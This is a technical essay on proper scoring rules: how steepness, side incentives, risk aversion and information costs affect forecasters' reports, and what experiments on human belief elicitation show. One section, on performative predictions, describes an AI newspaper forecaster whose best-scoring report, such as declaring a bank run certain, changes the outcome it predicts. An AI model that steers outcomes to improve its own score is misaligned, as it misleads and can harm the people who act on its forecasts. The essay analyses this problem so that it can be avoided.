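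MacKay describes a rule under which an earthquake forecaster's pay falls in proportion to the forecast probability, whether or not there is an earthquake. If there is one, the pay falls further, by minus the logarithm of that probability. The rule's curvature is 1/p, almost the same as the logarithmic rule's when p is small. Reporting 1 in 100 million for a risk of 1 in 10,000 would again cost about 0.0008 of the normal pay.

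The exponential loss does heavily penalize understating a small risk. In the form that Agarwal gives for probabilities, the engineer's report has an excess loss of about 0.98. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 10,000, on a scale where a fifty-fifty report loses 1. Few people could pay such a penalty, and an evaluator would have to wait a very long time to see one.

In practice, however, people often limit the logarithmic loss to keep it finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and shows that this floor makes the score improper. In the dam example, every report below 0.001 has the same loss if the dam fails, and lower reports have a smaller loss if it does not, so the best report is zero. Reporting zero has a lower expected loss than reporting the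 true risk whenever that risk is below about 0.0027. *AlphaBet* notes that its quadratic reward needs no floor and so stays strictly proper, though at probabilities this small it gives almost no incentive to report accurately.

### Steeper rules are also noisier

Under a steeper rule, a forecaster loses more expected score by deviating from the truthful forecast. At any single probability, however, the steeper rule does not make the deviation easier for an evaluator to detect from outcomes.

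Take a forecaster who reports p + d instead of p, and look at the difference between the two losses on one question. The mean of this difference is the excess loss, about ½wd². Its standard deviation measures how much luck affects it. To find that, start with the gap between a report's loss if the event happens and its loss if it does not. From the formulas for the two losses, the gap is −G′(q), whose size MacKay's "exposure" describes. Moving the report by d changes the gap by about wd. A yes/no outcome with probability p turns a gap into a standard deviation when we multiply by √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation is about w|d|√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the mean by it gives

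signal-to-noise ratio ≈ |d| / (2√(p(1 − p))).

The curvature has cancelled. The result holds for every smooth proper rule with positive curvature at p, and it needs no common scale. For a true probability of 0.70 and a report of 0.72, exact calculation gives:

| Rule, in its original units | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.00098 | 0.0445 | 0.0220 |
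| Quadratic | 0.00040 | 0.0183 | 0.0218 |
| Spherical | 0.00044 | 0.0203 | 0.0217 |

The average penalty is more than twice as large under the logarithmic rule as under the quadratic rule, but the noise grows in about the same proportion. On a single question, the noise is about 46 times the average penalty whichever rule the evaluator uses.

The ratio does depend on p. It equals the deviation at p = 0.5 and about five times the deviation at p = 0.99, because outcomes are more predictable there. The choice of rule therefore matters again when an evaluator pools questions with different probabilities, because the rule then determines how much each question counts.

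A forecaster who is off by 0.01 on each of two questions, with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, has ratios of 0.010 and 0.023 on the separate questions. Adding the two losses gives a ratio of about 0.025 under the logarithmic rule, 0.018 under the quadratic and 0.014 under the spherical. Under the quadratic or spherical rule, the evaluator would do better to drop the 0.5 question, which adds mostly noise. If the second question has a true probability of 0.99 and both deviations are 0.001, the combined ratio under the logarithmic rule is 2.6 times the ratio under the quadratic.

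For small deviations on independent questions, the logarithmic rule is the best choice. The pooled ratio is highest when each question's curvature is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of its outcome's variance, as it is under the logarithmic rule. This holds whatever the sizes of the individual deviations, as long as each is small relative to both p and 1 − p. But the logarithmic rule can give an infinite loss, and a single one would make the pooled score useless for judging a forecaster's other reports.

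### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the logarithmic rule's penalty for an error depends on which probabilities the forecaster gets wrong. Moving a small amount d of probability from outcome i to outcome j raises the expected loss by about ½d²(1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the true probabilities. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. By this formula, moving half a percentage point between the second and third candidates adds about nine times as much expected loss as moving it between the first and second. Under the quadratic rule, summed over all outcomes, both errors add 2d².

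The ordering at equal probabilities changes too. Bickel's scale extends to n outcomes, with multipliers of 1/ln n for the logarithmic rule, n/(n − 1) for his quadratic rule and √n/(√n − 1) for the spherical. When all n outcomes are equally likely, the normalised excess loss is a constant times the sum of the squared deviations:

| Number of outcomes | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
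| 2 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 3.34 | 1.05 | 2.88 |

At equal probabilities, the logarithmic rule is the flattest of the three only when there are two or three outcomes. With four or more outcomes, the quadratic rule is the flattest, and with thirteen or more, the logarithmic rule is the steepest.

The rules can also disagree about who did better on a single question, but only if it has more than two possible outcomes. In MacKay's example, one person gives Brazil a 50 per cent chance of beating Ghana, with 30 per cent for a draw and 20 for a loss. Another gives 55, 45 and 0. Brazil wins. The second person gave the actual result a higher probability and so has the better logarithmic score, but the first has the better Brier score because they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

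Such disagreements mostly average out. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford exam on which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The students' rankings by total quadratic score and by total logarithmic score had a correlation of 0.991. On one question, though, a tenth of the students would have ranked lower under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic rule by at least 21 per cent of the class.

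### What should count as close to the truth

In *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (1983), Friedman proposed a requirement stronger than strict properness. A rule is "effective" if, under some measure of distance between forecasts, a report farther from the truthful forecast always has a worse expected score. The quadratic rule is effective under ordinary straight-line distance, and the spherical rule is effective under a distance that depends on the angle between the two forecasts, treated as vectors.

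The logarithmic rule is not effective, meaning that no measure of distance between forecasts always ranks them as the rule's expected score does. Suppose three people forecast a race between three horses. Ann's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Ben's are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Cleo's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If each had to submit one of the other two forecasts, the logarithmic rule would lead Ann to choose Cleo's, Cleo to choose Ben's and Ben to choose Ann's. In each case the chosen forecast has an expected excess loss of 0.57 nats and the rejected one 0.76. For a distance to agree with these choices, the distance from Ann to Cleo would have to be smaller than that from Ann to Ben, which would have to be smaller than that from Ben to Cleo, which would have to be smaller than that from Ann to Cleo, and this is impossible. The quadratic rule avoids the contradiction because the three forecasts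 are equally far apart in Euclidean distance, so each person is indifferent between the other two.

Friedman argued that effectiveness keeps forecasters near their true beliefs when they have to choose from a limited menu of distributions. In his reply, *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?* (1985), Nau showed that effectiveness adds a kind of transitivity to strict properness, a consistency requirement like the one the three racegoers violate. He found this hard to justify as a demand on behaviour. His objection seems right to me in the racegoers' case, because Ann doesn't share Ben's beliefs and so never needs to make her choice consistent with his.

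Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, asked for a different property, which he called neutrality, where swapping the report and the truth leaves the excess loss unchanged. He was concerned with experiments that test competing theories against each other. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 0.90 and its rival gives it 0.99. Under the logarithmic rule, the rival's excess loss is 0.144 nats if the first theory is right, but the first theory's is 0.071 nats if the rival is right. Bickel reports that Selten proved that only the quadratic rule is neutral, which extends Savage's result for two outcomes.

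Neutrality is desirable if the two mistakes are equally bad. Forecasting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.90 puts the chance of a surprise at a tenth of its real value, and someone insuring against surprises would want that mistake penalized more heavily. *Scoring Rules Education* takes this view and treats the logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty as an advantage.

Supporters of the logarithmic rule also point to its locality: the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With more than two outcomes, it is the only proper rule with this property. The original 1966 proof assumed a differentiable formula, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this assumption is unnecessary. Under this local rule, MacKay's second football forecaster would not have lost to someone who gave Brazil a lower chance.

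None of these properties limits slack. The spherical rule is effective, but at a true probability of 0.99 it lets the report fall more than five times as far below the truth as the logarithmic rule does. With three or more outcomes, only the quadratic rule is neutral and only the logarithmic rule is local, so no rule is both.

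## How outside incentives move a forecaster's report

Slack does no harm if the forecaster cares only about the score, because the truthful report is still the best one. But if the forecaster also gains from shifting the report, even a tiny gain moves the best report away from the truth, because the expected loss is flat at the truthful report.

### A benefit that rises with the report

Suppose a consultant's client likes optimistic forecasts, and each unit of reported probability brings the consultant a benefit b, measured in the same units as the loss. Raising the report from 0.70 to 0.71 is worth 0.01b. The consultant's best report is the q that minimises expected loss minus bq.

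Differentiating the excess loss G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q) with respect to q gives w(q)(q − p). The best report is where this marginal loss equals the marginal benefit b, so

q − p = b / w(q).

The formula is exact as long as the report stays between 0 and 1. At the truthful report, the marginal loss is zero and the marginal benefit is b, so the forecaster always gains from a small enough shift in the rewarded direction.

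Under the quadratic rule, w is 2. With b = 0.02 and a true probability of 0.70, the best report is 0.71. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 lowers the expected score by 0.0001 but gains 0.0002 from the outside incentive. Reporting 0.72 would lower the expected score by 0.0004 and gain 0.0004, leaving the consultant no better off than telling the truth. Halving b halves the shift, but any positive b has some effect.

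The shift is bq(1 − q) under the logarithmic rule and b(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2) under the spherical rule. The next table compares the three rules on Bickel's scale, where the scores of a fifty-fifty report and a perfect one differ by 1. That scale multiplies the quadratic loss by four, so b becomes 0.08.

| True probability | Logarithmic shift | Quadratic shift | Spherical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
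| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.010 (stops at 1) |

The choice of rule affects the shift more than the slack, because theslack depends on the square root of the curvature and the shift depends on the curvature itself. At 0.9, the spherical rule's shift is almost four times the logarithmic rule's, while its slack is only about twice as wide.

For the same reason, raising the stakes reduces the effect of a side incentive more than it reduces the slack under a fixed tolerance. If an evaluator multiplies every loss by ten and the side benefit stays the same, the consultant's shift falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. Under a fixed tolerance, narrowing the slack tenfold required multiplying every loss by 100.

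### An interest in the decision

The benefit often comes all at once, because someone acts on the forecast. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a decision maker asks an expert for a forecast and then chooses the action that looks best given that forecast. The expert has their own preferences over the actions, and so has a reason to misreport to bring about the one they prefer.

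Suppose a fruit grower covers the crop whenever the forecast chance of frost is above 0.30, and the forecaster sells the covers for a commission worth 0.01 on the quadratic scale. If the forecaster believes the chance is 0.25, reporting just above 0.30 lowers their expected score by about 0.0025, which is less than the commission. The forecaster gains from exaggerating in this way for any belief between 0.20 and 0.30. Below 0.20, the expected loss in score exceeds the commission, and above 0.30, a truthful report already sells the cover.

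In general, let V be the most that the expert can gain by changing the decision. No misreport is worth making if its excess loss is greater than V, so V acts as the tolerance. Under a strongly proper rule with constant λ, the earlier limit on slack becomes

|q − p| ≤ √(2V / λ).

For the cover seller this gives 0.10. Multiplying the stakes by 100 would make the range of beliefs at which the seller gains by lying only ten times narrower, leaving beliefs between 0.29 and 0.30.

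*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* develops a class of rules under which such experts do best by reporting their true beliefs. One way to do this is to subtract from the expert's payment whatever each decision is worth to them. If the grower deducts 0.01 from the forecaster's score whenever she buys a cover, the deduction cancels the commission and leaves an ordinary proper score. She has to know the size of the commission to do this.

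### Risk aversion

The proofs of properness assume a forecaster who wants the highest expected score. A person whose pay depends on the score may prefer a safer payment with a lower average. Even with no outside interest in the report, such a forecaster gains by moving it towards one half, where the two possible scores are closer together.

Bickel calculated how far. He gave the forecaster exponential utility, −e^(−score/R), where R is the risk tolerance: the larger it is, the less the forecaster minds risk. For a yes/no event, the best report satisfies

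odds of the report = odds of the belief × e^(−gap/R),

where the odds of q are q/(1 − q) and the gap is the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not. An extra point of score is worth more to a risk-averse person in the outcome where they do badly, so they shift some probability to that outcome.

Under the logarithmic rule the gap is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, and the equation has an exact solution: raise the odds of the belief to the power 1/(1 + 1.44/R). The other two rules need numerical methods. A forecaster who believes 0.80 would report:

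| Risk tolerance | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.603 |

Bickel found that when a forecaster's risk tolerance equaled the difference in score between a fifty-fifty report and a perfect one (a risk tolerance of 1), the largest shift at any belief was about 0.20. With a risk tolerance ten times that difference, the largest shift was under 0.04. He considered this reassuring because few assessments involve stakes anywhere near a person's risk tolerance. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, the logarithmic rule keeps every shift on a yes/no question below 0.03 if it pays less than about $1,400 per nat, or roughly $970 between a fifty-fifty report and certainty in the right answer.

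The logarithmic rule had the smallest maximum shift in almost every case he tried, which surprised him because it is the only one of the three with an unlimited penalty. The gap explains this result. When R is large, the shift is about p(1 − p) × gap / R. The curvature cancels out because a steeper rule penalizes a deviation more, but the deviation also removes more risk. On his scale, the logarithmic rule has a smaller gap than the spherical rule for reports between one half and 0.885, and a smaller gap than the quadratic rule up to 0.904.

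The order reverses for beliefs near 0 or 1, where the quadratic and spherical rules distort less. Bickel also warned that the ranking does not hold on every scale. He gave the example of a scale that keeps the full score for certainty and otherwise favours the logarithmic rule as little as possible. On that scale, with four possible answers, the quadratic rule has a smaller maximum shift than the logarithmic rule, though he considered such a scale artificial. His figures are also for an ideal forecaster with one kind of utility function, and he noted that real people may shade their reports more.

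Raising the stakes reduces the distortion from a side benefit but increases the distortion from risk aversion. Suppose a forecaster with a risk tolerance of $10,000 believes an event has a probability of 0.80 and receives a side benefit from a client worth $80 per unit of reported probability. If the quadratic rule pays $100 more for a perfect report than for a fifty-fifty one, the side benefit alone would shift the report by 0.10 and risk aversion alone would shift it by 0.004. Raising the $100 to $1,000 cuts the shift from the side benefit to 0.01 but increases the shift from risk aversion to 0.036. An evaluator who knew the forecaster's utility function could avoid this trade-off by choosing payments whose utilities follow a proper rule, as Winkler showed in 1969, but evaluators rarely know that function.

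### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the probability it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is therefore a function f(q) of the report q, and the report is accurate if it is a fixed point, where f(q) = q.

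An example shows why the best-scoring report differs from the fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.64 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the real risk. The only accurate report is 0.80, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.160. A report of 0.90 raises the chance of a run to 0.82 and is wrong by 0.08, yet its expected loss is only 0.154 because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

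The derivative of the expected loss now has a second term for the effect on the outcome, and setting the total to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) G′(q) / w(q).

This again has the form b/w. The factor f′(q) is the report's influence on the outcome, and G′(q) is how much lower the loss is if the event happens than if it does not. Their product is the side incentive b, which the scoring rule itself creates. In the example, b is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and dividing by the curvature w = 2 gives the error of 0.08.

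The error is zero only if the report has no influence at the margin or the forecaster would lose the same amount under either outcome. Under the quadratic rule, these losses are equal only at a report of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some f makes that point the only accurate report but not the best-scoring one. They also show that if f is random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range.

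They also bound the error. If L is the greatest influence the report can have, the error is at most L times G's largest slope, divided by G's smallest curvature. For the quadratic rule and a yes/no event, this bound is L × |q − ½|, which is at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report is also within L/(1 − L) × |q − ½| of the fixed point. The bank example reaches both bounds exactly.

Applying the ratio of slope to curvature at each report gives the largest possible error under the other rules too. In the bank example, L is 0.2:

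| Rule | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.044 | 0.22 L |
| Quadratic | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 | 0.50 L |
| Spherical | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 1.00 L |

Multiplying a rule by a constant changes its slope and its curvature equally, so higher stakes do not help at all.

With only two outcomes, a specially built rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. If the slope of G grows like e^(Kq), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a larger K gives a smaller error. But it also makes the stakes very uneven. With an influence of 0.2, limiting the error to 0.01 requires K = 20, and a small deviation then lowers the expected score 28 times as much at two thirds as at one half. Limiting the error to 0.001 raises that factor to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that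 every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A model trained with such a rule might therefore be poor at judging probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for small L the best achievable bound grows at least in proportion to L.

To estimate the typical error, they simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and randomly generated linear influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared differences). Their general bound was usually far above the actual error. The simulations used toy models in which the forecast often strongly influenced the outcome, so they provide little evidence about how often real forecasts would go wrong.

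A forecast can have several fixed points, so accuracy isn't the only concern. The researchers' version of the bank run has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 1. The newspaper announces that a run is certain, and the chance of one becomes 0.946. The expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate report of 0.1, after which the bank would probably have survived. Exponential rules would keep the report close to a fixed point, but the forecaster would still favour either the highest or the lowest one. Training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the report remove this preference.

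### Paying forecasters to learn

So far we have treated the forecaster's knowledge as fixed. But acquiring it takes effort, and a proper rule may reward that effort poorly. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), studies a forecaster who must predict one flip of a coin of unknown bias, and who can first flip the coin as often as they like at a cost of c per flip.

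*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that someone who reports a one-half chance of heads without ever flipping the coin is as truthful as someone who flips it a thousand times before reporting. Every proper rule rewards both for reporting what they believe, but the rules differ in how much the expected score rises when a forecaster moves from the first belief to the second.

After n flips, one more typically moves the estimate by about √(p(1 − p))/n. The expected gain in score is half the curvature times the square of that, so it shrinks quickly as n grows. The forecaster stops when the gain falls to c, which happens at

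n ≈ √(p(1 − p) w(p) / (2c)).

Under the quadratic rule with c = 0.0001, the forecaster flips a fair coin about 50 times, which leaves a typical error of 0.07. That is seven times the shift from a side incentive of 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, which the forecaster will make only if the stakes are sixteen times as high. Errors from too few flips fall on both sides of the truth, while a side incentive pushes every report the same way.

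Neyman and colleagues scale the rules so that an uninformed forecaster scores 0 and a perfectly informed one averages 1 over all possible coin biases. As the cost of a flip approaches zero, the average error under the logarithmic rule is about 3 per cent above the lowest that any proper rule can achieve, compared with about 10 per cent under the quadratic rule and about 17 per cent under the spherical rule. The order changes if the evaluator mainly wants to avoid large errors. For minimising the sixteenth power of the error, the quadratic rule is almost optimal, and at still higher powers the spherical rule beats both. The largest errors occur for coins that are close to fair, where the spherical rule has most of its curvature.

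Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, look for the rule that gives the greatest worst-case reward for learning among rules that keep a truthful forecaster's expected score between 0 and 1. If the designer knows only that each new piece of information has at least a certain variance, the quadratic rule is the unique best among smooth rules as that variance shrinks, because it has the highest minimum curvature. If the information comes from coin flips, the logarithmic rule is best. A flip is less informative when the coin is heavily biased, and the rule's extra curvature there compensates. By the formula for n, a forecaster under the logarithmic rule flips every coin about equally often, while under the quadratic rule a coin with a bias of 0.9 gets only 30 flips, compared with 50 for a fair coin.

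A designer who knows the forecaster's starting belief can do much better. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, require every score to lie between 0 and 1 and let the forecaster either make an effort or not. The best rule then has a G shaped like a V, with its corner at the starting belief. For a starting belief of one half, this is the zero-one score. If effort would move the belief to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, it raises the expected score by 0.10 under the zero-one score and by 0.01 under the quadratic rule. If effort would move the belief half as far, the gains are 0.05 and 0.0025.

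The corner has to be in the right place. If the starting belief is 0.7 and the news moves it to 0.6 or 0.8, a rule with its corner at one half gives the forecaster no expected gain from learning the news, while the quadratic rule still gives 0.01. Li and colleagues show that no rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic rule guarantees.

Like the zero-one score, every V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, so many other reports tie with the truthful one. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the truthful report uniquely best again, while barely weakening the incentive for effort. But a mixture with 1 per cent of the quadratic rule has a curvature of only 0.02 away from the corner. The consultant's side incentive of 0.02, which moved the report by 0.01 under the full quadratic rule,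 would lead someone who believes the probability is 0.6 to report 1 under this mixture.

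## Experiments with human forecasters

In the last section, a consultant shifted a forecast by one percentage point for a net gain of 0.0001. A real person might not notice a gain or loss that small, in which case a proper scoring rule would do little to keep their reports accurate. By the early 1970s this worried some psychologists, since experimenters had begun to pay people for accurate answers and to trust those answers because of the payment.

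### The flat-maximum argument

An experimenter who can't see what a participant believes can make the truthful answer the most profitable one, then assume that a participant who wants money has given it. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) called this practice "validation by cupidity" in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. They objected that expected earnings usually have a flat maximum, meaning that answers far from the best one can earn almost as much.

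In one of their examples, a participant judges which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The best policy is to choose the first object whenever it is probably the brighter one. If all probabilities come up equally often, a participant who chooses the first object only when its probability of being brighter exceeds 75 per cent loses only about 8 per cent of the best possible earnings. Picking a new cutoff at random on every trial loses less than 12 per cent.

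For probability estimates, Winterfeldt and Edwards saw no remedy except higher stakes. Higher stakes increase the money lost through an error but leave the loss unchanged as a percentage of earnings. They thought the amount of money was what mattered, and pointed to an experiment that had paid students up to $10 for a single response. They were still "very pessimistic" about scoring rules. They also admitted that nobody knew how flat was too flat, since no experiment had yet varied the payoffs under a proper rule.

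They did not predict which errors people would make. If earnings hardly depend on the answer, people may answer at random, save effort, or follow their own theory of the experiment's purpose. They also thought a scoring rule might teach people what a probability estimate means, which would help regardless of the money.

### Early comparisons

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) compared probability estimates made with and without payoffs. Participants revised their estimates as evidence arrived, usually by less than Bayes's theorem requires. Those who received payoffs learned more and differed less from one another, but the estimates came closest to Bayes's theorem under a condition that Phillips and Edwards called "formally inappropriate".

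Payment helped, but the experiment could not show whether anyone misreported, because someone who revises too little and reports sincerely can give the same answer as someone who revises correctly but reports a smaller change.

Two other early studies compared how scoring rules rank forecasters. Bickel reports that Winkler, in a 1971 study of American football forecasts, found that the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules ranked people similarly once he averaged over several tasks. Staël von Holstein found similar results in 1970 with 72 people forecasting share prices and 30 forecasting the weather, although one weather forecaster moved 15 places when the spherical rule replaced the logarithmic one. Neither result shows whether a rule changes what people report.

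According to Bickel, the choice among the three scoring rules in Jensen and Peterson's 1973 experiment made little difference to the probabilities people reported, but the steepness of the payoffs mattered. With steeper payoffs, people tended to give a lower probability to the answer they thought most likely.

If people neglected small losses, steeper payoffs should have brought their reports closer to their beliefs. Bickel attributes the lower reports under steeper payoffs to risk aversion, which makes people hedge more as the stakes rise. But people who had carelessly overstated their confidence at low stakes would also have lowered their reports, to correct them. An experimenter needs to know people's true beliefs to tell hedging from this kind of correction.

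### Showing and withholding the payoffs

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) solved this problem by asking people to report a probability they had just been given. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw would select the red one. They then stated how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Each student did this in ten rounds, giving two more estimates per round after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

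The payment followed the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of q gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Each chance is 1 minus the quadratic loss. Since the only possible payments are $8 and nothing, a person who wants the best overall chance of winning should report truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk.

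When the true probability is 0.8, a truthful report wins 84 per cent of the time, a report of 0.7 wins 83 per cent and a report of 0.6 wins 80 per cent. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 therefore costs a forecaster an average of 8 cents if that estimate is chosen for payment. The experimenters paid for only one of the three estimates in each of two rounds out of ten, so the average loss per misreported estimate was about half a cent.

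Every student read that the most accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Each treatment had about 60 students, and the treatments differed in what else students saw about the payoffs. A "false" report in the table is any report that differs from the stated probability. The last three columns cover only the rounds in which that probability was not one half.

| Treatment | What students saw about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports | Towards one half | Towards the nearer extreme |
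|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool for computing the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description | The payment procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No information | Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Students in the information treatment, who saw the chances, misreported about twice as often as students in the no-information treatment, who did not. Half of the students in the no-information treatment were truthful in every round, compared with 15 per cent in the information treatment. Students who were told only that accuracy pays gave the most accurate reports, which fits fairly well with Winterfeldt and Edwards's idea that a scoring rule might work as an instruction.

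Few of the false reports were slips. In the information treatment they were off by 0.167 on average, and when the stated probability was not one half, 40.6 per cent of reports were false even if errors of up to five points are ignored. Yet a student who was off by 0.167 on every estimate would expect to lose only about 45 cents in a session that paid about $20.

In a further treatment, 60 students began without the numbers and saw their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. When the stated probability was not one half, 27.5 per cent of reports in the last two rounds moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7 per cent towards one half. The treatment therefore supports the claim that payoff information increases misreporting, but not Danz and colleagues' description of the increase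 as growing bias towards the centre.

The ordinary quadratic rule gave similar results online, again with 60 people per treatment. When the stated probability was not one half, 39.2 per cent of reports were false with payoff information and 25.6 per cent without it.

### Why cheap errors can matter

Danz and colleagues argue that when a false report lowers the chance of winning so little, other attractions can outweigh the loss. For example, someone who believes red is 99 per cent likely can report 89 per cent instead. This raises their chance of winning from 2 to 21 per cent if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 99.99 to 98.79 per cent if it is red. Their overall chance falls by one percentage point, but the false report may look attractive to anyone who compares the two changes without weighting them by probability.

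The resulting errors can mislead a researcher because they do not average out. To show this, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students. The students added numbers, chose whether to compete in a tournament, and estimated their chance of ranking first. Without payoff information, men put that chance 15 points higher than women with the same performance, and this difference in confidence explained part of the gender gap in tournament entry. With payoff information, the difference in confidence was 4 points, and confidence explained none of the gap in entry.

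This demonstration is weaker than the urn experiment because nobody knew the students' true beliefs. The 11-point difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance, since the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 8 points for that difference.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with starker payoffs, such as whether a probability is above 30 per cent. This helps if the researcher only needs to know which side of the threshold a belief is on. But as with the fruit grower's covers, someone whose belief is close to the threshold, say 31 per cent, loses very little by answering "below".

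### Other payment schemes and later checks

In the standard form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) scheme, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the report is above that number, the participant wins the prize when the event happens. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize with a probability equal to the number. A truthful report always selects the better of these two bets. If the random number is uniformly distributed, the excess loss is ½(q − p)², half the loss from the same error under the binarized rule with the same prize.

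Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that revealing the BDM payoffs also increased false reports, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding. Participants spent as long on the tasks whether or not they saw the payoffs, so they were probably still trying.

Danz and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Holt and Smith that used BDM, the quadratic rule and a menu of lotteries. When the true probability was one half, between 20 and 33 per cent of reports were false. The best-performing method was a version of BDM that did not explain how each report changed the chance of winning.

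Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, who also ran the urn experiment, conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), that the incentives in the most popular schemes discourage truthful reporting. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyse the experiment's original data. A reanalysis can test the original analysis, but not whether other people would behave the same way.

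### Indifference, risk aversion or confusion

Under the quadratic rule, a ten-point error lowers the expected score by the same amount in either direction. Indifference to small losses therefore explains why people might deviate from the truthful forecast, but not why they would favour one direction. Yet in the information treatment, errors towards one half were more common than errors towards the nearer extreme (p = 0.058).

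The effect of the calculator is also hard to explain by indifference to small losses alone. The calculator showed students exactly how little they would lose by misreporting, yet false reports became less common when the stated probability was not one half (p = 0.056). But it also pointed to the best report, so the result does not isolate the effect of indifference. A better test would change only the $8 prize. Raising it should reduce errors caused by indifference to small losses, but would not make the payoff table easier to understand. None of the Pittsburgh treatments varied the prize.

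Ordinary risk aversion is a poor explanation for the urn results. Under the binarized rule, anyone who only wants the best chance of winning has no reason to hedge. Danz and colleagues also measured each student's attitude to risk and found that it predicted neither false reports nor the pull towards one half, though with about 60 students per treatment they could have missed a weak relationship. Risk aversion could still explain the results of the older experiments that paid in money. To address this, Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, admitted only people whose choices showed no aversion to risk at the stakes involved.

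Students could have been confused about the question or the payoffs. Confusion about the question can't explain most of the false reports, because students who saw no payoff numbers answered it fairly well. Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 per cent of the false reports in the information treatment to the task itself, 25 per cent to failure to combine the two chances of winning, and 37 per cent to some other feature of the incentives. These shares are rough because they come from comparing different groups of students.

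That last 37 per cent could include hedging, a preference for similar chances of winning whichever urn comes up. The students' comments show how hard hedging is to separate from confusion. One student stayed near fifty-fifty because it gave a 75 per cent chance of winning with either urn, and described this as risk aversion. Another thought the same 75 per cent was "my best chance of making the most money", which is wrong because a truthful report of 0.8 wins 84 per cent of the time.

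Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting question and asked 162 people to choose among the same pairs of lotteries, with a known chance that each lottery in the pair would count. When the chance of red was 20 per cent, 51 per cent chose a pair that was more even than the best one, and 20 per cent chose a more lopsided pair. The payoffs alone can evidently draw people towards the centre, but either a dislike of uneven chances or miscalculation could explain these choices. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, attributed the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. The 2022 paper allows for either explanation.

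### What carries over to a trained forecaster

A machine-learning model usually learns through an optimiser, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average loss. The optimiser follows the slope of the loss, so it can adjust the parameters even when the excess loss is very small. Under the quadratic rule, the slope is 2(q − p), so a report that is off by 0.01 has an excess loss of only 0.0001 but a slope of 0.02.

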